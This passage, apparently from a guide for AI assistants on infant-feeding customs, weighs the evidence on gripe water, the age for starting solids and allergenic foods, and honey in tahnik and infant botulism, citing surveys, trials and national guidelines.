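An overdose can also cause diarrhoea, high blood sodium and blood that is too alkaline, though Reckitt Benckiser describes symptoms after an overdose as rare. The only side effect the company lists at ordinary doses is an allergic reaction, whose frequency is unknown. If a well baby over a month old gets an occasional measured spoonful of the British product, an assistant can say that it probably won't help but is unlikely to do harm.

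### When doctors prescribe it

An assistant that presents gripe water as a grandmother's mistake will sometimes contradict the family's doctor. *Self-medication for infants with colic in Lagos, Nigeria* (Oshikoya, Senbanjo and Njokanma, 2009) reported interviews with 800 mothers at 20 vaccination clinics in 2006. Of the 558 babies whose mothers reported colic, 378 got treatment at home and 157 went to a hospital. Mothers gave gripe water to 30% of the babies they medicated at home.

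About 59% of the babies taken to hospital (93) were given a prescription, and 43% of these prescriptions included gripe water. Oshikoya and colleagues later describe this as 43% of doctors prescribing it, and Adhisivam repeats that version. But the numbers fit 40 of the 93 babies being prescribed gripe water, or about a quarter of all the babies taken to hospital. Only 39 mothers were counselled about what colic is and how long it lasts. Doctors may have been prescribing because parents wanted to leave with a medicine.

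Hospitals in India disagree as well. Fortis Healthcare, a hospital group, publishes a dose table that starts at two weeks of age. Medanta, another hospital group, says in *Gripe Water for Babies* that clinicians advise against giving gripe water before four weeks under any circumstances, and recommends asking a paediatrician first if the baby is between four and twelve weeks old. In Jain and colleagues' survey, 61% of the mothers who did not use gripe water gave their doctor's advice as the reason, so doctors' views seem to reach families.

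The Lagos survey also shows what families might use instead of gripe water. Doctors most often prescribed Nospamin (homatropine methylbromide), which relaxes the gut. Dicyclomine, a drug in the same broad class, reduces colic but causes serious side effects, including deaths, in about 5% of babies, according to the 2003 fennel trial. At home, 13 babies had a herbal mixture containing naphthalene, the chemical in some mothballs. Oshikoya and colleagues had previously reported a death from such preparations. If an assistant persuades a mother to give up gripe water and she turns to one of these remedies, the baby is worse off.

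### What a licence or a label certifies

In the UK, Woodward's is a licensed medicine sold without a prescription. Its licence fixes the recipe, doses, age limits and warnings, and doctors and nurses can report suspected side effects to the regulator. But the licensed use is relief of "distress associated with wind", not colic. To support this use, the licence document describes bicarbonate as a well-established antacid and dill as a widely used remedy for flatulence, but it cites no trial. So the NHS can advise doctors not to prescribe a product that the regulator allows shops to sell, and neither is making a mistake.

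The US banned Woodward's as an unapproved drug in 1993, according to Australian Pharmacist. Manufacturers then sold alcohol-free gripe waters as dietary supplements, which do not need FDA approval before sale. A supplement label gives the manufacturer's own account of the contents. Solid Starts' *Gripe water for babies* points out that ingredients and manufacturing vary between brands and that there is no clear dosing guidance. The FDA can still act after a problem occurs, as it did in Minnesota.

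In India, shops sell gripe water freely, although Jain and colleagues say that drug regulators have not approved it for infants. Some brands are Ayurvedic products, and a claim such as "ensures healthy growth" would go far beyond what the British licence allows. Oshikoya and colleagues class gripe water in Nigeria as an over-the-counter medicine. They say the national regulator had registered only a few of the herbal medicines in circulation, so parents there cannot assume that anyone has checked a herbal product bought at a market.

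Whether gripe water is legally a medicine affects which babies count as exclusively breastfed. WHO's definition allows medicines, so a breastfed baby in Britain could be given licensed gripe water and still qualify. Jain and colleagues, however, counted every baby given gripe water as not exclusively breastfed.

### What to find out before answering

The baby's age matters most. The British product is not for babies under one month, and an assistant can give that as a firm limit even if the family's bottle lists a dose for newborns. Colic also becomes a less likely cause of crying as a baby gets older, and PrescQIPP advises looking for another cause if severe crying continues after four months.

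The assistant should then ask the parent to read out the ingredients or send a photograph of the label. The parent has reason to stop using the bottle if it contains alcohol or if the label doesn't name its herbs. Babies with kidney problems should not have the British product. Parents should give it two hours apart from other medicines and throw it away 14 days after opening.

The assistant's answer can depend on how much gripe water a baby has and how often. Most of the mothers in Puducherry gave it at least once a day, many to aid general digestion, and a baby with no symptoms gains nothing from that. The British maximum for a baby under six months is six 5 ml spoonfuls a day, or 30 ml. That is only about 3% of the fluid in 900 ml of milk, so it is unlikely to displace much. Filling a bottle with gripe water or herbal tea causes the same problem as giving bottles of water.

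Parents may also give gripe water instead of taking a baby to a doctor. Among the Lagos mothers, 37% named refusing feeds as a sign of colic and 7% named fever. Both can be signs of malaria, sepsis or another dangerous infection. A baby who has a fever, refuses feeds, vomits repeatedly, has blood in the stool or is not gaining weight needs medical care. The assistant should ask about these signs before it discusses any remedy.

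If the baby is well, the parents may need more help than the baby does. Colic is closely linked with depression in mothers and raises the risk that someone will shake the baby. PrescQIPP suggests holding the baby, gentle rocking, white noise or a warm bath, and says parents who still feel unable to cope may need a referral to a specialist. An exhausted parent can also put the baby down somewhere safe and leave the room for a few minutes.

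## When to start solid food

Many European paediatricians would accept a grandmother giving a four-month-old some mashed banana. Until 2001 WHO advised starting solid food at four to six months, so she may be repeating what a clinic told her when her own children were small. Because medical authorities disagree about solid food at four or five months, an assistant can't be as definite about it as it can be in saying that a breastfed newborn doesn't need water.

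WHO (2023) recommends starting complementary foods at six months (180 days) while breastfeeding continues. The recommendation is strong, but the evidence for it has low certainty. WHO adds that this is advice for whole populations and that some infants may benefit from starting earlier, but it doesn't say which ones.

ESPGHAN's *Infant Feeding Guidance Summary*, part of the society's 2026 campaign, advises parents not to introduce solids before 17 completed weeks or delay them beyond 26 weeks. The society recommends exclusive breastfeeding for at least 17 weeks, and exclusive or "predominant" breastfeeding (which also allows water or tea) for about six months.

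Starting solids at 26 weeks (182 days) is consistent with both positions, which differ on the nine weeks before that. An assistant that tells a parent "European paediatricians say to start at four months" misquotes them, because four months is only the earliest age they accept.

Until recently, WHO and ESPGHAN also defined "complementary food" differently. WHO included infant formula, so a baby fed formula from birth had technically started complementary feeding on the first day, and the 2001 advice did not cover when that baby should start solids. WHO's 2023 guideline counts only foods other than milk, as ESPGHAN does. Evidence on formula-fed babies is still limited. ESPGHAN's full position paper, Fewtrell, Bronsky and colleagues (2017), *Complementary Feeding*, cites a single randomised trial, in which 147 mostly formula-fed infants started solids either at three to four months or at six.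 The starting age made no difference to their growth, body composition or energy intake up to 12 months.

### What governments tell parents

The fullest comparison of national advice is *National Recommendations for Infant and Young Child Feeding*, by Koletzko, Lehmann Hirsch and colleagues (2020). They sent a questionnaire to health ministries and paediatric experts in the 53 countries of WHO's European Region. People in 48 countries replied, and 45 of those countries had national recommendations. Not everyone answered every question, so the totals in the table differ.

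| Age the country recommends | Before six months | At six months | After six months | Countries answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal age for starting solids | 9 | 25 | 0 | 34 |
| Earliest acceptable age | 31 | 6 | 1 | 38 |
| Latest acceptable age | 1 | 25 | 3 | 29 |
| Age for meat or other iron-rich food | 4 | 26 | 13 | 43 |

The most common advice was to start solid food ideally at six months and no earlier than four months, the earliest age given by 27 of the 38 countries. Only six of 40 countries gave different ages for breastfed and formula-fed babies, and nearly all of those let formula-fed babies start sooner. Some countries also seem to use the term "exclusive breastfeeding" loosely. Of 45 countries, 42 said they promoted it for six months, but in answer to another question, 23 of 44 recommended other liquids alongside breast milk during that time.

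Both sides of the argument can cite this survey. BVKJ, the association of German primary-care paediatricians, says that advice to start between the fifth and seventh months agrees with 82% of European national recommendations. That figure represents the 31 of 38 countries whose earliest recommended age for solids is below six months. The claim leaves out that 25 of 34 countries (74%) name six months as the ideal age.

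The survey answers date from 2016 and 2017, and Germany has since changed its advice, which was to breastfeed exclusively for four to six months. AWMF's *S3-Leitlinie Stilldauer und Interventionen zur Stillförderung* (2026), a guideline in the national register of medical guidelines, recommends exclusive or predominant breastfeeding until the end of the sixth month. The panel passed the recommendation with 92% of 25 votes but gave it the weaker of two grades, whereas WHO called its own recommendation strong. BVKJ dissented, partly because Germany's guideline on allergy prevention still recommends starting solids between the end of the fourth month and the sixth. German parents can therefore find two current guidelines in the same register that give different ages.

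The other countries in this comparison are closer to WHO's guidance. The NHS tells British parents to start at around six months. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention says about six months and not before four months. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council says around six months, and the country's allergy society agrees but adds that parents should not start before four months. India's health ministry recommends only breast milk for six months and solid food after that.

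Secondary accounts of national advice are unreliable. *Clinical variability in complementary feeding counseling in Türkiye* reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics supports starting at around six months, but *Complementary Feeding in the Clinical Practice*, a survey of Italian paediatricians, reports that the academy suggests four to six months. Accounts of Sweden's advice also differ. *Nurturing the Early Life Gut Microbiome and Immune Maturation* lists Sweden among the countries that say around six months, while an outside expert at a press briefing, transcribed in Science Media Center's *Empfehlung zur Stilldauer* (2026), put it among those that allow solids after four months. Both could be right, since according to Fewtrell and colleagues' 2017 paper, Sweden let breastfed babies have "small tastes" from four months, provided that these did not replace milk. An assistant that had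 read only one of these two accounts would then repeat only half of Sweden's advice.

### Infection

The main reason to wait is that solid food brings germs from the water, the bowl and the hands that prepare it. Like water, it can also displace breast milk and its antibodies. WHO changed its advice in 2001 after commissioning a review of 16 studies. Only two of them were randomised trials, both in a low-income setting.

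Fewtrell and colleagues consider a finding from Belarus the most relevant for richer countries. Babies who had only breast milk for six months had lower odds of a stomach or bowel infection than babies who had only breast milk for three months and were then partly breastfed (odds ratio 0.61, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.93). If 10 in 100 of the second group caught such an infection, about 6 in 100 of the first group would have. But the mothers chose when to stop exclusive breastfeeding, so the groups may have differed in other ways. And the comparison group stopped at three months, which ESPGHAN also considers too early. We can therefore infer little from the study about a baby who starts solids at 20 weeks.

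Koletzko, Jochum and colleagues (2026) give the case against in *Breastfeeding Recommendations*. They were delegates to the German panel and reject its conclusions, so they are not neutral. They cite a Norwegian study of about 70,000 infants in which those who started solids earlier had no more infections that needed hospital treatment. This is compatible with the Belarusian result, because that study also counted mild episodes that parents treat at home. They also cite a recent WHO-commissioned review that found the timing of solids had little or no effect on diarrhoea or respiratory infections worldwide.

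That review weakens the case for a universal rule, but it doesn't show that early solids are safe where the water is dirty. Averaging over many households can hide a harm that occurs mainly in some of them, and mothers in places with dirty water may start solids earlier or later because a baby is already ill. Even the German dissenters accept that WHO's advice rests mainly on protection against infection in poorer countries, so both sides broadly agree that the risk depends on where the baby lives.

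### Iron, growth and readiness

Babies are born with a store of iron and use up much of it in the first four to six months. Breast milk contains little iron, although babies absorb it well. Fewtrell and colleagues reviewed two randomised trials and a handful of observational studies and concluded that solids from four months, alongside breastfeeding, may improve iron stores somewhat, even in babies at low risk of deficiency. WHO says in its remarks that early solids, even with added iron, don't adequately prevent iron-deficiency anaemia in high-risk populations. Both can be true, because a small rise in stored iron may not prevent anaemia in a vulnerable baby.

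What the baby eats probably matters more than a few weeks' difference in timing. In the European survey, 35 of 41 countries recommended vegetables among the first foods, and only 14 recommended meat. A baby who starts on carrot purée at 18 weeks gets almost no extra iron from it. Midwives can also protect a baby's iron stores by waiting before clamping the umbilical cord, and doctors can prescribe iron drops for babies born early or small.

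Babies grow about equally well whether they start solids at four months or six. In EAT, a British trial of early allergenic foods, the babies who started early had a slightly higher body mass index at 12 months (0.40 against 0.29 standard deviations above the reference average), but there was no significant difference at three years. A trial of 100 Icelandic babies found no difference in growth between those exclusively breastfed for four months and those exclusively breastfed for six. Mothers' milk supply also keeps up with babies' needs better than many families expect. One study found that exclusively breastfed babies' milk intake rose between 17 and 26 weeks, and all of them grew normally. But 90% of those mothers had university degrees, and other mothers may have less time or help to keep breastfeeding.

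The disagreement about readiness is partly about the kind of food. WHO's guideline treats sitting without support as an important sign of readiness and links it to how mature the gut, kidneys and immune system are. The paediatric societies reply that a baby needs to sit up for finger foods but not for purée from a spoon, and that they know of no evidence linking a baby's posture to kidney maturity. Fewtrell and colleagues say the gut and kidneys can cope with solid food by four months and that babies typically learn to swallow purée from a spoon between four and six months.

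In *ESPGHAN's 2008 recommendation for early introduction of complementary foods* (2011), Cattaneo, Williams and colleagues agreed that readiness varies from baby to baby but expected fewer babies to be ready before six months than after. They wanted health workers to teach parents the signs of readiness instead of prescribing an age. An assistant can teach those signs under either recommendation. The NHS lists three: the baby can sit and hold its head steady, can bring food to its own mouth, and swallows more food than it pushes out. It warns that chewing fists or waking at night doesn't mean a baby is ready, though relatives often take these as signs.

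### Food allergy

American paediatricians used to tell parents to keep peanuts, eggs and shellfish from babies until at least age one, and parents with older children may remember this advice. *Dietary Approaches for Complementary Feeding* reports that by 2019 the American Academy of Pediatrics had concluded that waiting beyond four to six months doesn't prevent allergic disease. Two British trials did much to change doctors' minds.

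LEAP (Learning Early About Peanut Allergy), which Du Toit and colleagues published in 2015, enrolled 640 infants aged four to eleven months who had severe eczema, egg allergy or both. The researchers excluded infants who reacted strongly to a peanut skin test and randomly assigned the others either to eat peanut regularly or to avoid it until age five.

The EAT (Enquiring About Tolerance) study, published by Perkin and colleagues in 2016, enrolled 1,303 exclusively breastfed babies from the general population. One group was to start six allergenic foods (peanut, egg, cow's milk, sesame, white fish and wheat) from three months while continuing to breastfeed. The other was to follow British advice and wait until about six months. The researchers counted the children who developed an allergy to any of the six foods between the ages of one and three.

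| Children with a food allergy | Avoided or started later | Started early |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP, all infants (peanut) | 17.2% | 3.2% |
| LEAP, no reaction to the first skin test | 13.7% | 1.9% |
| LEAP, mild reaction to the first skin test | 35.3% | 10.6% |
| EAT, intention to treat (any of six foods) | 42 of 595 (7.1%) | 32 of 567 (5.6%) |
| EAT, per protocol (any of six foods) | 38 of 524 (7.3%) | 5 of 208 (2.4%) |

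In the LEAP trial, eating peanut prevented about 14 cases of peanut allergy for every 100 high-risk infants, or one case for every seven infants.

EAT is harder to interpret because its two analyses disagree. An intention-to-treat analysis counts every child in their assigned group, whatever the child actually ate. This keeps the comparison fair because the groups were assigned at random. On this analysis, the difference between 7.1% and 5.6% could easily be due to chance. A per-protocol analysis counts only the families who did what the trial asked. In the early group, that meant that before six months of age, the baby ate at least five of the six foods in roughly the intended amounts for at least five weeks. Most families didn't manage this. Among the children whose families did, allergy was about two-thirds less common, and none developed a peanut allergy.

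But the families who followed the protocol may have had babies who were less allergic to begin with. If a baby who is already becoming allergic to egg gets a rash or spits the egg out, and her parents stop giving it, she drops out of the per-protocol group. The remaining babies would then have fewer allergies even if the early foods had no effect.

Subtracting one analysis from the other gives a rough check. Of the 567 babies in the early group, 359 did not complete the diet, and 27 of them (7.5%) developed an allergy. If the foods had no effect and the difference were all selection, the early group should have had about 40 allergies, like the other group. Five of the 208 babies who completed the diet developed an allergy, which would leave 35 cases among the 359, or nearly 10%. The actual 7.5% fits better with the foods protecting the babies who ate them. But the gap between 27 and 35 cases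 is small enough to be chance, so this is only a hint.

A later Scandinavian trial, PreventADALL, gives firmer support. It enrolled almost 2,400 babies from the general population, and half of the families gave tastes of peanut, milk, wheat and egg from three months. In a 2026 commentary, Koletzko and colleagues report 60% fewer food allergies at age three. Because the risk was small to begin with, the difference in the trial's own report (Skjerven and colleagues, 2022) was 1.6 percentage points, or about 16 children in every 1,000. The commentary also cites a 70% reduction in milk allergy, but only four children in the trial had a milk allergy.

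These trials show that delaying allergenic foods is a mistake where food allergy is common. They are less helpful for choosing between four and six months. The LEAP infants were nearly eight months old on average when they joined, so a family that starts solids at 26 weeks and offers peanut soon afterwards is still early by LEAP's standard. The early group in EAT started at a median of 16 weeks, and the PreventADALL babies started even younger. Both ages are below ESPGHAN's minimum, and *Early-Life Nutrition*, a 2026 review, advises against starting before four months to prevent allergy. The comparison group in EAT started at a median of 24 weeks, so more than half of those babies had solids before the age WHO recommends. Neither EAT nor PreventADALL compared 20 weeks with 26, the choice most parents ask about.

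The European allergy academy's guideline nevertheless identifies four to six months as the most effective time to introduce peanut, a reasonable inference from trials on either side of that window. The societies also point out that babies in randomised trials who started solids at about four to six months didn't stop breastfeeding any sooner, which removes one of the usual objections.

### The argument between WHO and the societies

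Eleven organisations signed *World Health Organization (WHO) guideline on the complementary feeding of infants* in 2024. They included two allergy organisations from outside Europe and paediatric gastroenterology societies from Latin America, the Arab countries and Asia, so the dispute did not simply divide Europe from the rest of the world. The eleven organisations agreed with WHO about varied diets, unhealthy foods, supplements and responding to a baby's hunger.

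The societies objected that WHO had left out allergy and had covered readiness in only one poorly supported comment. They also asked which infants WHO meant when it said that some might benefit from starting earlier. They instead recommended at least four months of exclusive or full breastfeeding, with about six months as a desirable goal. They said that where food allergy is common, parents could include well-cooked egg or peanut whenever they start solids, from 17 weeks onwards. The societies criticised WHO for making strong recommendations on weak evidence, but they did not rate the certainty of their own.

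Much of the paper was about milk. The societies preferred formula to animal milk from six to twelve months for families who can afford it and prepare it safely, partly because cow's milk contains more protein and may contribute to obesity. They accepted full-fat animal milk for other families. They also said that WHO had misquoted ESPGHAN on follow-up formula. WHO's guideline lists ESPGHAN among the societies that consider such milks unnecessary, but ESPGHAN's position is that toddlers don't routinely need them, though they can help supply iron and vitamin D.

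Other complaints concerned WHO's process. It held no open consultation, and its reviews covered studies only up to the end of 2020 or early 2021, although the guideline came out in 2023. WHO's authors answered in a letter in November 2024 (Grummer-Strawn, Lutter and colleagues, 2024), and the societies replied with their own letter in the same issue of the journal (Fewtrell, Baumann and colleagues, 2024). ESPGHAN's 2026 campaign still repeats the range of 17 to 26 weeks and most of the criticism.

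In 2011 Cattaneo and colleagues examined the first version of ESPGHAN's 17-to-26-week advice, from 2008. They questioned its literature search and its reading of the evidence, and called it expert opinion that "may be influenced by conflicts of interest". Shamir, Koletzko and colleagues (2012), members of ESPGHAN's nutrition committee, answered in a letter, and Cattaneo's group replied. Baby Milk Action's *Industry funding channelled through health professional bodies, such as ESPGHAN* (2024), a briefing by a campaign group, says at least 43% of the society's income comes from the food industry. ESPGHAN's *Statement on Promoting Breastfeeding and Interaction of Paediatric Associations* (2022), a response to calls for paediatric associations to refuse sponsorship from formula makers, describes the idea that such ties weaken support for breastfeeding as an assumption.

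The funding is a good reason to check ESPGHAN's claims against evidence from elsewhere, especially on milk. The society's position on milk suits formula makers, and their trade body had objected to the same WHO recommendation months earlier, according to NutraIngredients' *Pediatric medical societies take issue with WHO guidance on cow's milk* (2024). Companies that sell baby food also gain if parents start solids sooner. But public bodies paid for most of LEAP and EAT, and the allergy findings don't depend on ESPGHAN. WHO's supporters have been accused of bias too. In a 2026 commentary, Koletzko and colleagues accuse the coordinators of the German guideline of framing their questions to favour WHO's advice and of rejecting requests to consider food allergy and iron.

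The allergy complaint is the strongest, because WHO set one age for rich and poor countries without weighing randomised trials that bear directly on it. The arguments over readiness and iron are also about evidence, but they would change little about what a parent does. The risk of infection and the choice of milk depend on the setting, and the two sides disagree about them less than their tone suggests. The complaints about consultation, out-of-date reviews and sponsorship are about process. They affect how much to trust each document, but a guideline produced by a poor process can still recommend the right age.

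### Two babies of 20 weeks

Suppose two breastfed girls are 20 weeks old, were born at term and are growing well. One lives in Melbourne, where food allergy is common and the tap water is safe. The other lives in a village where her family carries water from a river. Both girls watch their parents eat, and each has a grandmother who thinks it is time for some porridge. They are within ESPGHAN's age range for starting solids but 40 days younger than the age WHO recommends.

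The mother in Melbourne can reasonably start now or wait. An assistant can tell her that Australian advice is to start at around six months, and not before four, and that some specialists favour starting earlier to prevent allergies. If her baby holds her head steady and swallows from a spoon, small amounts of smooth food alongside breastfeeding are unlikely to do harm. The European Food Safety Authority's *Appropriate age range for introduction of complementary feeding into an infant's diet* cites the agency's earlier conclusion that starting between four and six months is safe for healthy full-term babies in the European Union, and conditions in Melbourne are similar. If the baby isn't ready, the mother loses little by waiting a few weeks. Even if the whole benefit seen in PreventADALL came from starting early, it would amount to about 16 fewer allergic children in every 1,000.

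The assistant should ask this mother whether her baby has eczema or an egg allergy. If the eczema is severe or the baby already reacts to egg, she should talk to a doctor soon about when and how to give peanut. Babies like hers had the most to gain in LEAP, and the researchers tested them before they ate any peanut. Otherwise, once the baby is eating solids, she can give well-cooked egg and smooth peanut butter mixed into other food. Whole nuts can choke a baby. Porridge is fine, but meat, lentils or a cereal with added iron are better sources of iron.

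The mother in the village should wait until six months to start solids. Her baby is much more likely to get diarrhoea from food made with river water, and less able to reach a clinic quickly if she does. Starting early probably wouldn't make the baby grow faster either. In a 1994 trial in Honduras, Cohen and colleagues gave some babies clean, ready-prepared solids from four months. Those babies drank less breast milk, took in no more energy overall, and grew no better than babies on breast milk alone. Home-made porridge with dirty water would be worse for her baby than the food used in the trial.

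ESPGHAN's leaflets are inconsistent about whether its recommendations apply to this baby. The *Infant Feeding Guidance Summary* limits them mainly to Europe and similar places with safe water and reliable health care. *Context Considerations*, from the same campaign, lists starting between 17 and 26 weeks among principles that apply to all infants "regardless of setting". But it also tells health workers to adapt these principles and to ask whether the water is safe. Waiting until 26 weeks fits both leaflets and WHO's guidance.

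If the village mother wants to start because she fears her milk is running out, she needs help with breastfeeding and someone to weigh the baby. If the baby was born early or small, the baby might need iron drops from a health worker, since early porridge won't supply enough iron. If the family has already started and won't stop, they can reduce the risk by boiling the water, cooking the food thoroughly, feeding it to the baby straight away and continuing to breastfeed.

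The assistant can't reliably tell from the country alone which of these answers fits. A family in Delhi with filtered water and a refrigerator may have more in common with the one in Melbourne, while a family in a European city may be living in temporary housing without a kitchen. As with HIV and formula, the assistant needs to ask about the home before answering.

From 26 weeks, both babies need solid food as well as milk, with a good source of iron from the start. ESPGHAN recommends that they be eating lumpy food by eight to ten months at the latest. Some families take "wait until six months" as a reason to be cautious and put off meat and eggs even longer. In the European survey, 13 of 43 countries recommended iron-rich food only from seven months or later, by which time a breastfed baby's iron stores may have run low.

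## Honey for newborns and dressings on the umbilical cord

Paediatricians agree that newborns shouldn't have honey and that nobody should put cow dung on the umbilical stump. An assistant can advise plainly against both and suggest replacements, such as softened date instead of honey and, in some places, an antiseptic instead of dung. This approach, called substitution, keeps a custom's purpose or form but replaces the hazardous part. The woven sleeping basket, covered in the next section, is another example. Replacements can also be hazardous, and the antiseptic has injured babies' eyes.

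### Who gives honey, and why

*Prelacteal feeding practices in Pakistan* (Asim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2020) reports that in Pakistan's 2012–13 national survey, 65% of children under two had received something other than breast milk in their first three days, and about 22% of mothers reported giving honey and sugar water. It also includes interviews with six mothers and six health workers in Punjab. Like the families in the Pakistani slum described earlier, families in Punjab want a respected relative to give the first feed. Some also believe that honey cleans the stomach and helps the baby pass its first stool.

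Hospitals don't always discourage this custom. One doctor said women arrive to give birth with a bottle of honey and rose water in their luggage, and that families who forget it can buy a first feed at the hospital's medical store. The doctor added that mothers ignore advice to give the first breast milk instead. One mother said an attendant at a private hospital gave her baby a first feed without asking, then kept hold of the baby until the mother paid. The mother knew that doctors now condemn these feeds, but said her family had to carry on its tradition.

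Mothers in *Barriers and facilitators to exclusive breastfeeding in rural Pakistan* named honey more often than any other first feed, and some thought it protected babies from fever and coughs. Families have taken the custom abroad. South Asian participants in *Engaging South Asian Communities in the United Kingdom* described an elder giving a newborn honey or chewed date before any milk, a practice they call *ghutti*.

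Many families also give honey well after birth. Al Yazeedi, Al Omari and Al Yazeedi (2026), in *Infant Honey Feeding and Associating Sociodemographic and Clinical Factors*, surveyed 3,222 mothers in Oman, and 38.7% said their child had eaten honey before the age of one. They gave it for coughs (15.2%) and immunity (11.6%) more often than for a birth rite (8.6%). About one in six mothers had felt pressure from others to give it. An assistant that warns only about honey in birth rites would miss most of this use.

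### What tahnik requires

The birth rite in the Omani survey was tahnik (also spelled tahneek), a Muslim custom. *Muslim birth customs* (Gatrad and Sheikh, 2001) describes it for British doctors from a Muslim perspective. Soon after the birth, and preferably before the first feed, a respected member of the family gently rubs a small piece of softened date on the baby's upper palate. The family hopes that some of that person's good qualities will pass to the child. Where dates are hard to find, people may use honey or another substitute.

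Some families see honey as more than a substitute for dates. One of the mothers in Punjab said that giving it followed the Prophet's example. Harun, Abdullah and colleagues (2021), in *Honey-borne infant botulism in tahnik practice*, consulted three Islamic scholars and religious texts and concluded that honey in tahnik did not originate in Islamic jurisprudence and that Muslims should not attribute it to the Prophet. For families without dates, they suggest raisins, figs, grapes, pomegranates or other sweet fruit. Questions on Islam's *Will you give information about spreading a piece of date* also recommends dates first but allows other sweet things.

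Three scholars can't speak for every Muslim community. An assistant shouldn't issue religious rulings, but it can say that dates are the usual choice, that scholars have accepted other fruit, and that the family can ask its own imam.

Parents may not discuss these customs with a midwife. Hassan (2022), in *Religious practices of Muslim women in the UK during maternity*, interviewed 31 mothers and mothers-to-be and 12 health workers in north-west England. Most families whispered the call to prayer to their newborn, but they often lacked the confidence to explain the practice to staff. *Towards a better understanding between non-Muslim primary care clinicians and Muslim patients* advises clinicians to bring up date and honey while planning the birth. If nobody does, parents may mention the honey in advance only to an AI assistant.

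### How honey can paralyse a baby

*Clostridium botulinum* is a soil bacterium that survives harsh conditions as a spore, a dormant form with a tough coat. Bees pick up spores while collecting nectar. Honey contains too little water for the bacteria to grow, so they don't produce toxin in it. According to *Infant Botulism* (Harris and Dabritz, 2024), healthy adults probably swallow spores regularly without noticing.

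In a young baby, the spores can germinate and the bacteria multiply in the large intestine. Their toxin crosses the gut wall and reaches the nerve endings, where it blocks the release of acetylcholine, the chemical that makes muscles contract. Constipation usually comes first. The baby then feeds poorly, becomes weak and floppy, and may be unable to breathe without a ventilator.

Older children resist the bacteria because they have a more settled mix of gut microbes and more of the bile acids that inhibit *Clostridium*. In experiments, mice with no gut bacteria, or with bacteria depleted by antibiotics, were easier to infect than normal mice, which supports the explanation about microbes. Human babies are most vulnerable at three to five months. In California, almost 90% of the 1,345 cases between 1976 and 2016 were in babies under six months.

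The usual advice to avoid honey for 12 months includes a margin of safety, because the gut doesn't suddenly change on the first birthday. The margin is not perfect, since *Human Botulism in France, 1875–2016* records two cases of botulism from gut infection in children aged 12 and 18 months.

Cooking honey or stirring it into hot tea doesn't make it safe for a baby, because the spores that cause most cases of infant botulism are highly resistant to heat. Harris and Dabritz mention a 2019 case in Israel that involved a contaminated honey cake.

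### How large the risk is

Infant botulism is rare. Harp, a doctor summarising a 2025 paper in *Pediatrics*, reports 2,943 confirmed cases worldwide from 2007 to 2021, or about 200 a year, most of them in the United States. Only 3.8% of the American babies with the illness had been exposed to honey, compared with 19.7% of those elsewhere. Al Yazeedi and colleagues say the same study linked 20% of all cases to honey, but that share seems to apply only outside the US. An assistant that repeated it as a worldwide figure would overstate honey's role.

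A baby who has never tasted honey can still get botulism, and investigators usually can't find the source. In Canada they confirmed one in only 6% of cases between 1979 and 2019, and it was honey every time. Soil and household dust also carry spores, and infant formula can too. An outbreak linked to the American formula ByHeart made 48 babies ill in 17 states before the authorities declared it over in February 2026. Medical Daily's *ByHeart Infant Formula Botulism Outbreak Post-Investigation 2026* (2026) reports that investigators found a genetic match in organic milk powder but not the root cause. In June, CDC (2026), the US public health agency, linked another outbreak to Nara Organics formula and told parents to stop using it.

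University of Hawaii's *Infant Botulism* raises a fair doubt about whether honey causes the illness. Parents used to give honey for constipation, an early symptom of botulism, so some babies may have had it because they were already ill. But this can't easily explain why bacteria in the honey match those in the patients. In a Californian study of ten honey samples, the bacteria in every sample fell into the same genetic group as the infant patient's. In Britain, doctors found the bacterium in both a two-month-old and the family's honey jar, according to *The hazards of honey* (2010). Cases linked to honey also fell after the American Academy of Pediatrics advised against it in 1981.

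Most jars of honey contain no detectable spores. Harris and Dabritz combined at least 70 surveys and found *C. botulinum* in 173 of 4,310 honey samples (4%). The rate was 26% in a Danish survey and 7% in the United States, while none of 122 British samples tested positive. But the British jar described above was contaminated, and finding none in 122 samples is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.5%. Parents can't identify a contaminated jar by its brand, price or purity.

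### Few reported cases in some regions

Many Omani families say that local honey has never hurt a baby they know of, and Oman, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Qatar have no reported cases of infant botulism. Al Yazeedi and colleagues suspect that doctors are missing cases, because confirming the diagnosis requires a stool test that few laboratories in the region can do.

Their survey gives only weak support for this. Children who had eaten honey were more likely to have had constipation (odds ratio 1.29) and muscle weakness (1.84, 95% confidence interval 1.15 to 2.95). Mothers reported both from memory, sometimes more than a year later, and some may have given honey because the baby was unwell. The survey was far too small to detect botulism. The United States has about 150 cases a year among roughly 3.6 million births, or about four per 100,000. At that rate, the expected number of cases among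 the survey's 3,222 children is about 0.13, so other causes must explain nearly all of the reported muscle weakness.

The lack of reports is also only weak evidence that honey is safe. At the American rate, a country with 80,000 births a year would have only about three cases of infant botulism annually. If those three floppy babies went to different hospitals and nobody tested their stools, the country could easily report none.

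France shows that both explanations can be partly right. Doctors there identified no case until 2004, then reported 15 infant cases by 2016, so they had probably missed some earlier. But 15 cases in 13 years, in a country with about 800,000 births a year, is only about a thirtieth of the American rate. Six of the French babies had eaten honey, and laboratories found no spores in any of the six samples.

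An assistant can therefore agree with an Omani grandmother that infant botulism is rare and that she has probably never seen it. The advice against honey still holds, because a baby doesn't need honey and the illness is severe. Among patients outside the US in the global count, half needed a breathing tube, and the average hospital stay was 27 days. American patients got antitoxin about four days sooner and stayed 12 days on average. A family far from a hospital that can recognise botulism has more reason to avoid honey, even if the local risk is low.

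### Whether the replacement is safe

Softened date is a better choice than honey, but chewing the date to soften it can pass infections to the baby. *Premastication*, a 2025 review of pre-chewed baby food, links the practice to syphilis, *Helicobacter pylori* (which causes stomach ulcers) and the bacteria that cause tooth decay. *Pre‐chewing for weaning* mentions a recent case in which a caregiver with HIV infected a child this way.

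A relative can instead mash the date with a little cooled boiled water and rub a thin smear of the paste on the baby's palate with a clean finger, so the respected elder can still perform the rite. A family that believes saliva carries the elder's virtues may feel that something is missing, and an assistant should acknowledge the change.

Some sweet substitutes for honey can carry the same spores. In a 1992 Japanese survey, laboratories found *C. botulinum* in two of 22 samples of raw sugar, two of 41 of brown sugar and two of five of molasses, but in no refined sugar. Jaggery, the unrefined sugar that some Pakistani families give newborns, is therefore a poor substitute. Fruit can also pick up spores from soil, and Harris and Dabritz say that researchers have neglected it for decades, so nobody can guarantee that a date is free of spores. The reason to choose a date over honey is that confirmed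 infections have been linked to honey.

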